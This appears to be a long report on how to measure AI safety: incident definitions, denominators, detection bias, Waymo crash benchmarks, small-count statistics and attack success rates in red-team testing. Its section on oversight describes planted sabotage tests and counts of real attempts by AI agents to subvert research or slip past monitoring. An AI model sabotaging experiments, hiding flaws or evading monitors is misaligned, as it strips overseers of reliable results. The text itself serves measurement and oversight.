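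A falling share can still be a problem, because if more capable models need much more testing and supervision, an 80% increase may not be enough. Cedar should publish both the amounts and the shares, and explain how much safety work it thinks its newest models need.

AI tools add another complication because they may help some teams more than others. Suppose they make Cedar's 90 safety researchers twice as productive and its other 1,110 researchers four times as productive. Safety researchers are still 7.5% of the total but do only about 3.9% of the work. Chan and colleagues recommend asking staff how much time AI saves them and comparing safety teams' answers with those of other teams. Such surveys are cheap, but people often misjudge their own productivity.

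#### What financial filings show

A company's financial filings may not show its safety budget. US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development costs, but not a separate figure for safety.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, states the company's legal duties on its cover. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty doesn't set any level of spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows the industry, concludes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A spending figure would help readers check this judgement about tone.

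The filing also shows how large total spending can get. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. With sums this large, a laboratory could double the pay of its whole safety team without noticeably changing safety's share of total spending. Safety's share of research staff, or of computing power used for research, would be more informative.

### Measuring oversight of AI research

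Staff numbers will also become less informative as AI systems do more of the research. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. Several of these concern the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

One measure a company can report is the percentage of sabotage attempts that its monitoring catches in a test. The company sets up a safe copy of its research environment and instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments, hide weaknesses in code or manipulate results. The test shows whether the company would notice sabotage, but not whether its AI systems would attempt any without instructions.

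Another metric, the number and severity of real attempts at subversion, measures an outcome. It and the share of planted attempts that monitoring catches are more useful together. For example, if monitoring catches half of the planted attempts and finds ten real ones, there may have been about 20 real attempts (invented figures). This assumes that real attempts are as easy to spot as planted ones, and they may well be harder.

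To measure everyday mistakes, a company can take a random sample of the code and analyses that AI systems produce and record how many have defects, how serious they are, and how long staff took to find them. It should separate the results by how much human review each item received. Suppose 2% of closely reviewed code changes turn out to have serious defects, compared with 9% of those that staff only glanced at. This would suggest that the close reviews are worth their time, provided that the two groups were similar to begin with. (If staff reviewed the riskiest changes most closely, the comparison would understate the benefit.)

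Chan and colleagues also suggest using software to record how researchers divide their time, including how much they spend checking AI output. This would capture safety work done outside the safety teams, so it would also help with the problem of shared work. Employees may object to the surveillance.

Most of these numbers are better for following one company over time than for comparing several, because companies may disagree about what counts as a defect or an attempt at subversion, and "human review" may mean anything from a quick look to a detailed audit. Some are also too sensitive to publish, so Chan and colleagues propose reporting figures such as subversion incidents and the use of computing power to governments confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

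### Candidate indicators

Few companies would need all the indicators in this table. The rows on planted sabotage, defects in AI-written code, and subversion use metrics adapted from Chan and colleagues.

| Indicator | Kind | Unit of reporting | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time-equivalent safety researchers, as a number and as a share of all researchers | Input | Organisation | Investor |
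| Share of research computing power used for safety | Input | Organisation | Regulator, in confidence |
| Share of high-risk products that outside experts tested before release | Activity | Organisation | Regulator |
| Share of safety reviews that changed or stopped a release | Activity | Organisation | Board |
| Attack success rate on a named public test | Test result | Model or system, stated clearly | Business customer, safety researcher |
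| Share of test conversations with unsafe advice | Test result | System | Business customer |
| Share of planted sabotage attempts that monitoring caught | Test result | Organisation | Board, regulator |
| Share of AI-written code changes with serious defects, by level of human review | Outcome | Organisation | Board |
| Attempts by AI agents to subvert research, per million tasks | Outcome | System | Safety researcher, or regulator in confidence |
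| Serious incidents per million sessions | Outcome | System | Business customer, insurer |
| Median days from discovering a severe flaw to fixing it | Outcome | System | Business customer, regulator |
| Yearly losses from AI incidents | Outcome | Organisation | Insurer, investor |

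## Defining a count so that two organisations get the same answer

Two companies with identical records could publish different rates of "serious incidents per million sessions" if they define "serious" or "session" differently. One might count a customer's panic attack as serious while the other doesn't, or start a new session after five minutes without a message while the other waits an hour. To get the same answer, they have to agree on these definitions in writing before they start counting.

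### A specification in eight parts

This table defines the indicator for the customer-service assistant that Alder sells. Alder and the thresholds are both invented, and companies that want comparable figures would have to agree on thresholds of their own.

| Part | What to decide | Alder's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Event | What counts as one incident | The assistant directly or indirectly causes harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. One fault is one incident, however many people it harms. |
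| 2. Severity threshold | How bad the harm must be | A death, an injury or mental health crisis that needs hospital treatment, a loss of over $10,000 to one person, or exposure of the private data of over 500 people |
| 3. Unit of reporting | What the number describes | The assistant as customers use it, with its filters and tools. Alder gives the version number. |
| 4. Boundary | Which uses and causes to include | All live use in all countries, including misuse and use through resellers, but not Alder's own testing |
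| 5. Denominator | What to divide by | Sessions. A session starts with a customer's message and ends after 30 minutes without one. |
| 6. Period | Which dates to cover | A calendar quarter, by the date of the harm rather than the date of discovery |
| 7. Detection method | How the company finds incidents | Complaints, legal claims, staff reports and a weekly review of 5,000 random sessions |
| 8. Corrections | What happens when facts change | Alder recalculates the past eight quarters, and publishes the old figure, the new figure and the reason. |

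The definition of the event follows the OECD's. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to one of four kinds of harm. These are harm to people's health (including mental health); disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights; and harm to property (including money), communities or the environment.

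The OECD classes near misses, where harm could plausibly have followed but didn't, as AI *hazards* rather than incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both events that caused harm and events that could have. A company with three harmful events and 40 near misses would therefore report three incidents under the OECD's definition and 43 under Wei and Heim's.

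The OECD's definition of a *serious* incident is harder to apply. It covers deaths, but otherwise mostly repeats the list of harms with the word "serious" added. Perset and Aranda acknowledge that seriousness depends heavily on context and that jurisdictions may define it differently. That flexibility suits governments, but companies need fixed thresholds, like those in the table, to compare rates.

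Perset and Aranda also note that many small incidents can add up to a serious one, so the specification needs a rule for grouping incidents. Suppose a fault in Alder's assistant makes it quote the wrong refund to 400 customers. Alder could count this as one incident or 400. Either rule can work, but Alder should also report how many people the fault affected.

### What the OECD's incident form covers

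The OECD's standard form for describing an incident supplies some parts of the specification. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects the form's 29 items from 88 candidates in four existing sources. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

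The severity field has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The field for the AI system's role helps set the boundary of the count. Its options include direct cause, contributing factor, human error, and overreliance or intentional misuse. Alder and Birch could agree, for example, to include incidents in which the AI was only a contributing factor.

However, the date, the name of the system and the name of the organisation are all optional, so a valid report might not show which company or quarter to count the incident under. The form also has no field for the amount of use. The closest is "breadth of deployment", with options from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors or countries. Perset and colleagues designed the form to help policymakers learn from individual incidents, and it seems well suited to that. To calculate a rate, a company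 has to add the denominator, the period, the detection method and the rule for corrections.

The denominator needs as precise a definition as the event. Suppose Alder has 12 serious incidents in a quarter. If a session ends after 30 minutes of inactivity, Alder counts 2 million sessions and reports 6 incidents per million. If the cutoff is five minutes, many of the same conversations split in two, and Alder might count 3 million sessions and report 4 incidents per million.

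The specification needs its last part because some information arrives late. For example, each time Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, updates its crash data, it lists the publication date, the last month covered, the government file it used and what it changed (Waymo, 2025). If the police report on a possibly serious crash hasn't arrived in time, the company marks the severity as unknown.

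### Shares of users and shares of messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A journalist could accurately write "one user in 670" or "one message in 2,000", and readers would probably find the first more alarming.

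The two percentages also use different definitions. The one for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages, though smaller, also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

The choice of denominator can change which problem looks more common. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These signs were as common as signs of suicidal planning or intent by share of users, but less common than signs of suicidal thinking by share of messages.

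Comparing companies by the share of messages that show signs of suicidal thinking is risky, because that share also depends on how much other users chat. At OpenAI's percentages, an invented chatbot with 1 million weekly users who send 50 million messages would have 1,500 users and 25,000 messages with such signs, or 0.05% of messages. A rival with the same number of users in distress, sending the same 25,000 messages, would have a share of only about 0.025% if its other users chatted twice as much, though its users would be no safer.

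The share of users also depends on the period measured. If the same million people used the chatbot every week and a different 1,500 showed signs each week, the share would be 0.15% for each week but 0.6% over four weeks. A company that reports monthly could look four times worse than one that reports weekly.

The share of users is better for estimating how many people may need help, and the share of messages for estimating how often the model has to handle the subject. Neither is an incident rate, because a user's distress is not a harm that the product caused. Measuring how well ChatGPT responds requires a third denominator, the conversations in which the subject comes up. In OpenAI's automated evaluation of over 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose difficult cases for this test, so the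 remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often real conversations on the subject go wrong.

A company can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the count along with the numbers of users, sessions and messages, so that readers can calculate the rates themselves, but OpenAI published only the percentages.

### Companies that look harder find more

In this invented example, Alder's assistant causes 100 serious incidents per million sessions and Birch's causes 200. Alder has a large monitoring team that finds 80% of its incidents, so it reports 80 per million. Birch relies on complaints and finds only 20%, so it reports 40 per million. Birch's reported rate is therefore half of Alder's, although its actual rate is twice as high.

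The simplest solution is for both companies to use the same detection method. For example, the same outside reviewers could read a random sample of each company's sessions. This takes a lot of work when events are rare, because reviewers would have to read 100,000 of Alder's sessions to find about ten incidents.

Alternatively, each company can estimate the share of incidents it finds. Birch could take a list of incidents from another source, such as 50 legal claims, and check how many its own monitoring had already found. If the answer is 10, the monitoring finds about 20%, and Birch can divide its reported rate of 40 by 0.2 to get 200. But with only 50 claims, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%, and the corrected rate anywhere from about 120 to 400. Incidents that lead to claims are probably easier to spot than others. If so, Birch finds less than 20% of all its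 incidents, and the true rate is above 200.

False alarms can also inflate counts of rare events. Suppose 500 messages in a million show real signs of suicidal thinking, and a detector finds 450 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other messages. The count would be about 1,450, nearly three times the true number. If the detector wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, the count would be about 550. OpenAI compares its own estimates to tests for a rare disease, in which healthy people can outnumber sick ones among the positive results. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable with these because its methods will change.

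### How a complaint form can change the count

Complaints look like an easy thing to count, but the number depends on how easily people can complain. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, provides a striking example. From January 2018, it required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and those with over 100 complaints a year had to publish figures every six months. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, compared the first reports:

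| Platform | Complaints, January–June 2018 | Complaints, July–December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 256,462 |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 250,957 |
| Facebook | 886 | 500 |

Facebook had the most users of the three, so it is very unlikely that it had hundreds of times fewer illegal posts. Heldt attributes the gap to the design of the complaint procedure. Twitter and YouTube put a NetzDG option in their usual menus for reporting posts. Facebook's usual menu covered only breaches of its own rules, so to complain under NetzDG people had to find a separate link beside the company's legal information. The form also warned them that false statements could be punishable. Germany's justice ministry also blamed a complicated form that was hard to find, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law*.

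The law required the procedure to be "easily recognisable, directly accessible and permanently available", but it didn't say where the form should be, so each company could decide for itself. Heldt concludes that the figures were barely usable for evaluating the law.

The platforms also had to decide what counted as one complaint. For the first half of 2018, Heldt gives 886 complaints for Facebook, while a table by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, gives 1,704 reported items. The figures probably differ because a single complaint can cover several posts. YouTube avoids the ambiguity by counting one complaint per item, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

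Percentages don't fully solve the problem. HIIG's table shows that Facebook acted on 21% of reported items, YouTube on 27% and Twitter on 11%. These figures are much closer together than the counts, but people who persevered with Facebook's form may have had stronger cases than people who ticked a box on Twitter. The same problem could arise with two chatbots if one had a "report harm" button under every answer and the other had only an email address.

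### Disengagements and crash rates

Developers of self-driving cars have published safety figures for longer than most AI companies, and two of their indicators make a useful contrast.

#### Why California dropped disengagements

For over a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report *disengagements*. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines these as occasions when the self-driving mode switched off because of a failure, or when safe driving required the test driver to take over immediately. The companies also reported their test miles, so anyone could calculate a disengagement rate.

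Even with a denominator, the rates were not comparable. Whether safety required the driver to take over was a matter of judgement, and a company that told its drivers to step in early would report more disengagements than one that told them to wait. A company could also improve its rate by testing on quiet roads. The reports left out tests in other states and all driving under commercial permits. The California Department of Motor Vehicles itself warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

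California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that end disengagement reports. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must instead report system failures, hard braking, vehicles that get stuck in traffic, crashes and miles travelled. Some provisions took effect immediately, and the state is phasing in others.

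The new definition of hard braking leaves much less to judgement. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Two engineers with the same log would get the same count. A low count still doesn't prove that a car is safe, since failing to brake for a pedestrian adds nothing to the count.

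#### Why crash rates are more comparable

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. These are the rates Waymo gives for 220.6 million miles without a human driver, up to March 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
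| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

Waymo's latest figures, up to June 2026, cover over 270 million miles. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

These rates are more comparable than disengagement rates, partly because injuries and inflated airbags are observable events that both police records and company reports include. Human driving has no equivalent of a disengagement. Waymo also publishes its miles and lists the government report number of each crash, so outsiders can check which crashes it counted.

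The benchmark also accounts for where the cars drive. Its rate for human drivers is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 2.03 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate is lower in San Francisco (0.70) than in Los Angeles (0.91), and the difference between the cities is larger when Waymo is compared with human drivers, with 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 62% fewer in Los Angeles. Within each city, Waymo weights the benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most.

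People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate using a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.7 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be around 73% lower.

Independent researchers have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, analysed crashes from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

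The researchers had to filter the company crash reports heavily to make them comparable with police records. Companies report crashes to the US road safety regulator under a standing order that for years covered trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers deleted hundreds of duplicate records, then removed about a quarter of the crashes for reasons such as the automation being off. They judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Comparing all 736 with police records would have made self-driving cars look more than four times worse than a like-for-like count does.

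#### Problems that remain

Most companies still don't publish their mileage. IIHS found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, but couldn't calculate a rate for either. California's new rules should help, but only for driving in California. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that a system with more miles or users has more chances to have an incident, so counts without exposure data are useful for spotting problems but not for comparing companies.

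*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares self-driving and human-driven cars without mileage, using the mix of crash types, such as the share that are rear-end collisions. This method can include every company that files reports, but it can't show who crashes more often. AI companies that won't reveal how many sessions they have could still publish what share of their incidents is of each type.

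The choice of event also affects the result. IIHS found that Waymo had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The figures cover different crashes and different years, so both may well be right, but they give very different impressions of the service.

The choice of which human drivers to use as the benchmark is also debatable. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that also used a stricter benchmark, drivers of the newest vehicles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles, so the choice made little difference in this case.

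Some differences remain uncorrected. The estimate of unreported crashes is national and may not fit each city. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The cars drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the rates don't show how they would do elsewhere. In 2025, the regulator raised the damage threshold for reporting minor crashes, so a later fall in total reports may not reflect safer driving, and injury crashes are a better basis for comparing years.

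### Zero incidents and other small counts

A company with no serious incidents can't claim that its rate is zero. Suppose the true chance of an incident in one session is *p*. The chance of no incidents in *n* independent sessions is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after *n* sessions with no incidents, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

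If Alder has no serious incidents in 2 million sessions, the upper bound on its serious incident rate is 1.5 per million sessions. To show that the rate is below 1 per million, Alder would need 3 million sessions without a serious incident. These figures assume that Alder finds every serious incident. If its monitoring finds only a fifth of them, the upper bound for the 2 million sessions is five times as high, at 7.5 per million.

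Waymo's data show how much exposure matters. Up to March 2026, the company recorded no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so its table shows a difference of −100% for all three.

| City | Million miles | Upper bound, per million miles (3/*n*) | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
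| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

In Los Angeles, the upper bound is well below the human rate, so the record there is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. The Atlanta record is weaker evidence because the upper bound there is not well below the human rate. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance, and there is a 29% chance that they would have had none.

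Small counts above zero cause similar trouble. Suppose Alder has four serious incidents and Birch has nine, over the same number of sessions. If the two products were equally safe, each of the 13 incidents would be equally likely to happen at either company. A split at least as uneven as four to nine would happen about 27% of the time (a two-sided *p*-value of 0.27), so the counts don't establish a difference. The split would have to be at least as uneven as two to eleven for the probability to fall below the conventional 5%.

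The products may still differ in safety, because the data are compatible with a true rate at Birch anywhere from about 0.6 to 10 times Alder's. A buyer who has to choose now might reasonably prefer Alder, but shouldn't pay much extra for it. If the same rates held over three times as many sessions, giving 12 incidents against 27, the probability would fall to about 2%.

When a small company compares itself with a large one, the small company's count usually limits the precision. Waymo, for example, had 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles. Once the human benchmark it was compared with covered more than 100 million miles, adding more human driving barely narrowed the uncertainty.

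Companies can prevent most misreadings by printing the count, the exposure and the interval together. For example, Alder could write "four serious incidents in 2 million sessions, or 2 per million (95% interval 0.5 to 5.1)".

### Lessons from workplace injury rates

US companies have used the same injury rate, the *total recordable incident rate* (TRIR), for about 50 years, and it follows much of the specification above. It is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses, multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked, which gives roughly the number per 100 full-time workers per year. Federal rules define which injuries are recordable, including those that need more than first aid or keep someone off work. Clients use the rate to choose contractors, and companies use it to judge managers.

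*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) argues that the rate is nevertheless a poor way to compare most companies. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, but the 95% interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its rate doubles, but chance could easily produce that change. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place.

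Hallowell and colleagues also analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They found that 96–98% of the variation in the injury rate was random, that past rates predicted future ones only with at least 100 months of data, and that the rate had no association with deaths. They concluded that companies shouldn't use the rate to compare firms or projects, or to measure whether a safety programme worked.

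The calculations about precision are sound, but the findings from the records are less certain. The paper gives a total of 3.26 trillion hours worked, which would take over 100 million full-time workers, so that number must be wrong. The finding about deaths also conflicts with US government research on mining, cited in SHP's *Safety Metrics*, in which traditional injury measures predicted later fatal events across a very large dataset. SHP still advises against relying on injury rates, because companies under-report injuries and misclassify their severity.

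The precision of an incident rate depends on the number of incidents rather than the number of sessions. As a rough guide, a rate is accurate to within 20% when it rests on about 100 incidents and to within 5% when it rests on about 1,500. Few companies will have that many serious incidents, though AI companies may have an advantage because some of their products have hundreds of millions of sessions.

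Companies could also count near misses, which are more common than injuries. But near misses are easier to overlook, so the count would depend even more on how hard the company looks, and it may not track the worst harms. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) suggests measuring the safeguards on dangerous work instead. An AI company could do the same by testing how often its filters and monitoring work. It can repeat these tests as many times as it needs without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

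## Comparing test results across models and systems

Attack success rates from different companies are often not comparable, even when each figure is accurate. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each design their own test, and Alder reports an attack success rate of 18% while Birch reports 2% (invented figures). The two products could still be equally easy to attack, because Alder may have let its testers try each harmful request ten times while Birch's testers tried once.

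Besides the safety of the product, five features of a test affect the rate:

| Feature | How it can change the rate |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Models answer mild requests more often than dangerous ones, so a test full of mild requests gives a higher rate. |
| Definition of success | Counting every answer that isn't a refusal gives a higher rate than counting only answers that would help someone do harm. |
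| Number of attempts | More attempts per request give a higher rate. |
| Grader | A grader that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones raises the rate, and one that overlooks harmful answers lowers it. |
| Model or system | Filters and other protections around a model usually lower the rate. |

### Two conditions for a valid comparison

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out when attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, such as the chance that a typical harmful request gets a harmful answer, and give two conditions that together are enough for a valid comparison.

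The first condition is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical example. If doctors compared the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on the old one, the new drug could look better even if it did nothing. Enrolling more patients wouldn't fix this. The second condition is *measurement validity*, which means that each test must accurately measure its intended probability.

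To meet these conditions, testers have to write down which responses count as a success, what population of harmful requests the prompts represent, and what the attackers know and can do. For Alder's assistant, a success could be any response that reveals another customer's private data. The population could be the requests that dishonest customers might make, and the attackers could have ten attempts each and no access to the model's internal workings. If Birch's test covers requests for dangerous medical advice instead, the two rates measure different things.

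Many published tests don't meet the second condition because their prompts aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study with 160 prompts, all meant to break AI companies' usage policies. Models answered 31% to 52% of these prompts on the first try, without any attack. But one prompt was a request to explain how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable reading of the policies. Chouldechova and colleagues also judged whether answering the ten prompts about political activities would violate OpenAI's policy, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two clearly acceptable ones. The original study had reported success rates of over 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's models to follow the company's own rules.

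Test results are also hard to compare when studies define failure differently. Most studies count any compliance with a harmful request as a safety failure, but researchers seldom explain how they decide whether a response complies. A model that agrees to help but gives useless instructions would fail some tests and pass others.

Chouldechova and colleagues took most of their examples from academic studies of older models, such as Meta's Llama 2, so the errors may be larger or smaller for current products, but their reasoning applies to any attack success rate. They also stress that red teaming doesn't have to produce a rate. A single example of a dangerous response can be enough to show a company what to fix.

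### Repeated attempts

An attack success rate usually measures the share of harmful *requests* that succeed, rather than the share of individual attempts, and testers may try each request many times. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Over 100 attempts, it is about 87%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the testers collected 392 responses to each request and picked the one that looked most like a success, but for the second they collected only one. With 392 attempts, even a request with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed at least once 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better.

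The researchers also sent the 160 prompts described above to a version of Llama 2 without using any attack method. They sent each prompt 50 times, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The most successful of 17 attack methods in the original study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

Some requests are much more likely to succeed than others, so real attempts are not fully independent. For example, two hypothetical models could both have an average success rate of 2% per attempt on 100 requests. If the first has a 2% chance of answering any request on each attempt, about 87 of the requests will have succeeded at least once after 100 attempts at each. If the second answers four of the requests half the time and never answers the other 96, only four will have succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this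 effect. When they changed a model's settings, its success rate on a single attempt mostly stayed near 20%, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts changed much more.

A reader therefore can't reliably convert a rate for one attempt into a rate for ten. The company has to measure both, which is easy if it records the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often don't explain how they calculated their rates, and that outsiders usually can't correct the figures without the results of individual attempts.

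The most useful number of attempts depends on the product. If Alder blocks an account after five suspicious messages, a rate over five attempts is more realistic than a rate over 100, at least for attackers who can't easily open new accounts.

### Mistakes by the grader

Testers often use another language model as a grader to decide which responses are harmful, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. Two numbers describe the grader's accuracy: *sensitivity*, the share of harmful responses it flags, and *specificity*, the share of harmless responses it passes.

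Suppose a product gives 1,000 responses, of which 20 are harmful, a true rate of 2%. A grader with a sensitivity of 90% flags 18 of the 20. If its specificity is 97%, it also flags 3% of the 980 harmless responses, or about 29. The measured rate would be 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. With a specificity of 99.5%, the grader would wrongly flag only about five responses, and the measured rate would be 2.3%. Two equally safe products could therefore get very different results because their makers used different graders.

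If the company knows how accurate its grader is, it can correct the rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first grader, this gives (0.047 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or about 2%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the specificity were 96%, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of about 0.9%, and if it were 98%, about 3.1%. To measure a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 1,100 harmless responses.

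When the true rate is low, it is easier to have people check the responses that the grader flags. In this example, they would read 47 responses and discard the 29 false alarms. The remaining 18 give a rate of 1.8%, which is slightly too low because the grader missed two harmful responses.

Using the same grader for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems produce harmful responses 50% of the time, and the grader correctly judges 80% of the responses from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other. They also cite a real case in which Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a particular way of responding safely that two graders frequently mistook for harmful behaviour. This rarely happened with other models. They recommend that testers report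 the grader's error rates separately for each system.

False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. The last two rows of the table below describe a perfectly safe model, and the calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of 2% per attempt, perfect grader | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| True rate of 0%, specificity of 97% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
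| True rate of 0%, specificity of 99.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

With 100 attempts and the weaker grader, a model that never does anything harmful would look worse than the 2% model does with a perfect grader. Anyone who reports a rate over many attempts should have people check the attempts graded as successful.

### Chance differences between tests

Even a perfect grader leaves some uncertainty, because a different set of prompts would have given a slightly different result. Say Alder's assistant fails on 6 of 200 prompts (3%) and Birch's fails on 10 of 200 (5%). The 95% margin of error for the difference is

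1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200) = 0.038

The difference is therefore 2 percentage points, give or take 3.8, so Alder's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.8 points lower than Birch's to 1.8 points higher. Testers would need about 1,500 prompts for each product to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 3% and 5%.

This calculation treats the two sets of prompts as separate samples. If both companies use the same 200 prompts, they can compare the results prompt by prompt, which is usually more precise. But that may not be precise enough here. Even if Birch's assistant also failed all six prompts that Alder's failed, the results would differ on only four prompts. If the products were equally safe, all four would favour the same product by chance one time in eight.

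A test is also less precise when many of its prompts are similar. If the 200 prompts are 40 ideas worded five ways each, and results within each group are moderately correlated (0.5), the test is only about as precise as one with 67 unrelated prompts, and the margin of error grows from 3.8 points to 6.6.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, propose statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question along with the performance of each AI model. They demonstrate the method on 22 language models and three ability benchmarks. According to NIST, it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Evaluators can also use it to see which questions are unusually hard and how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions.

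None of these methods corrects a biased test. If the grader with 97% specificity assessed 100,000 responses, the 95% interval would run from about 4.6% to 4.9%, far above the true rate of 2%.

### How the test setup changes the result

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the model does. A clear recent example is ARC-AGI-3, which measures ability rather than safety. Models play simple games without instructions and have to work out the rules and goals. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The *standard* setup is a minimal interface, the same for every company, in which a model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. The *provider adapter* uses features that the model's developer designed, such as keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensing long conversations.

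In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, which ARC Prize confirmed, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It did so with the provider adapter. These are the scores for three models on both setups, from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
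|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup, while Mowshowitz gave the score as 79% in November. On that setup, the Anthropic model was about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. A reader who compared OpenAI's 100% with Anthropic's 81.2% would instead conclude that OpenAI's model was 19 points ahead.

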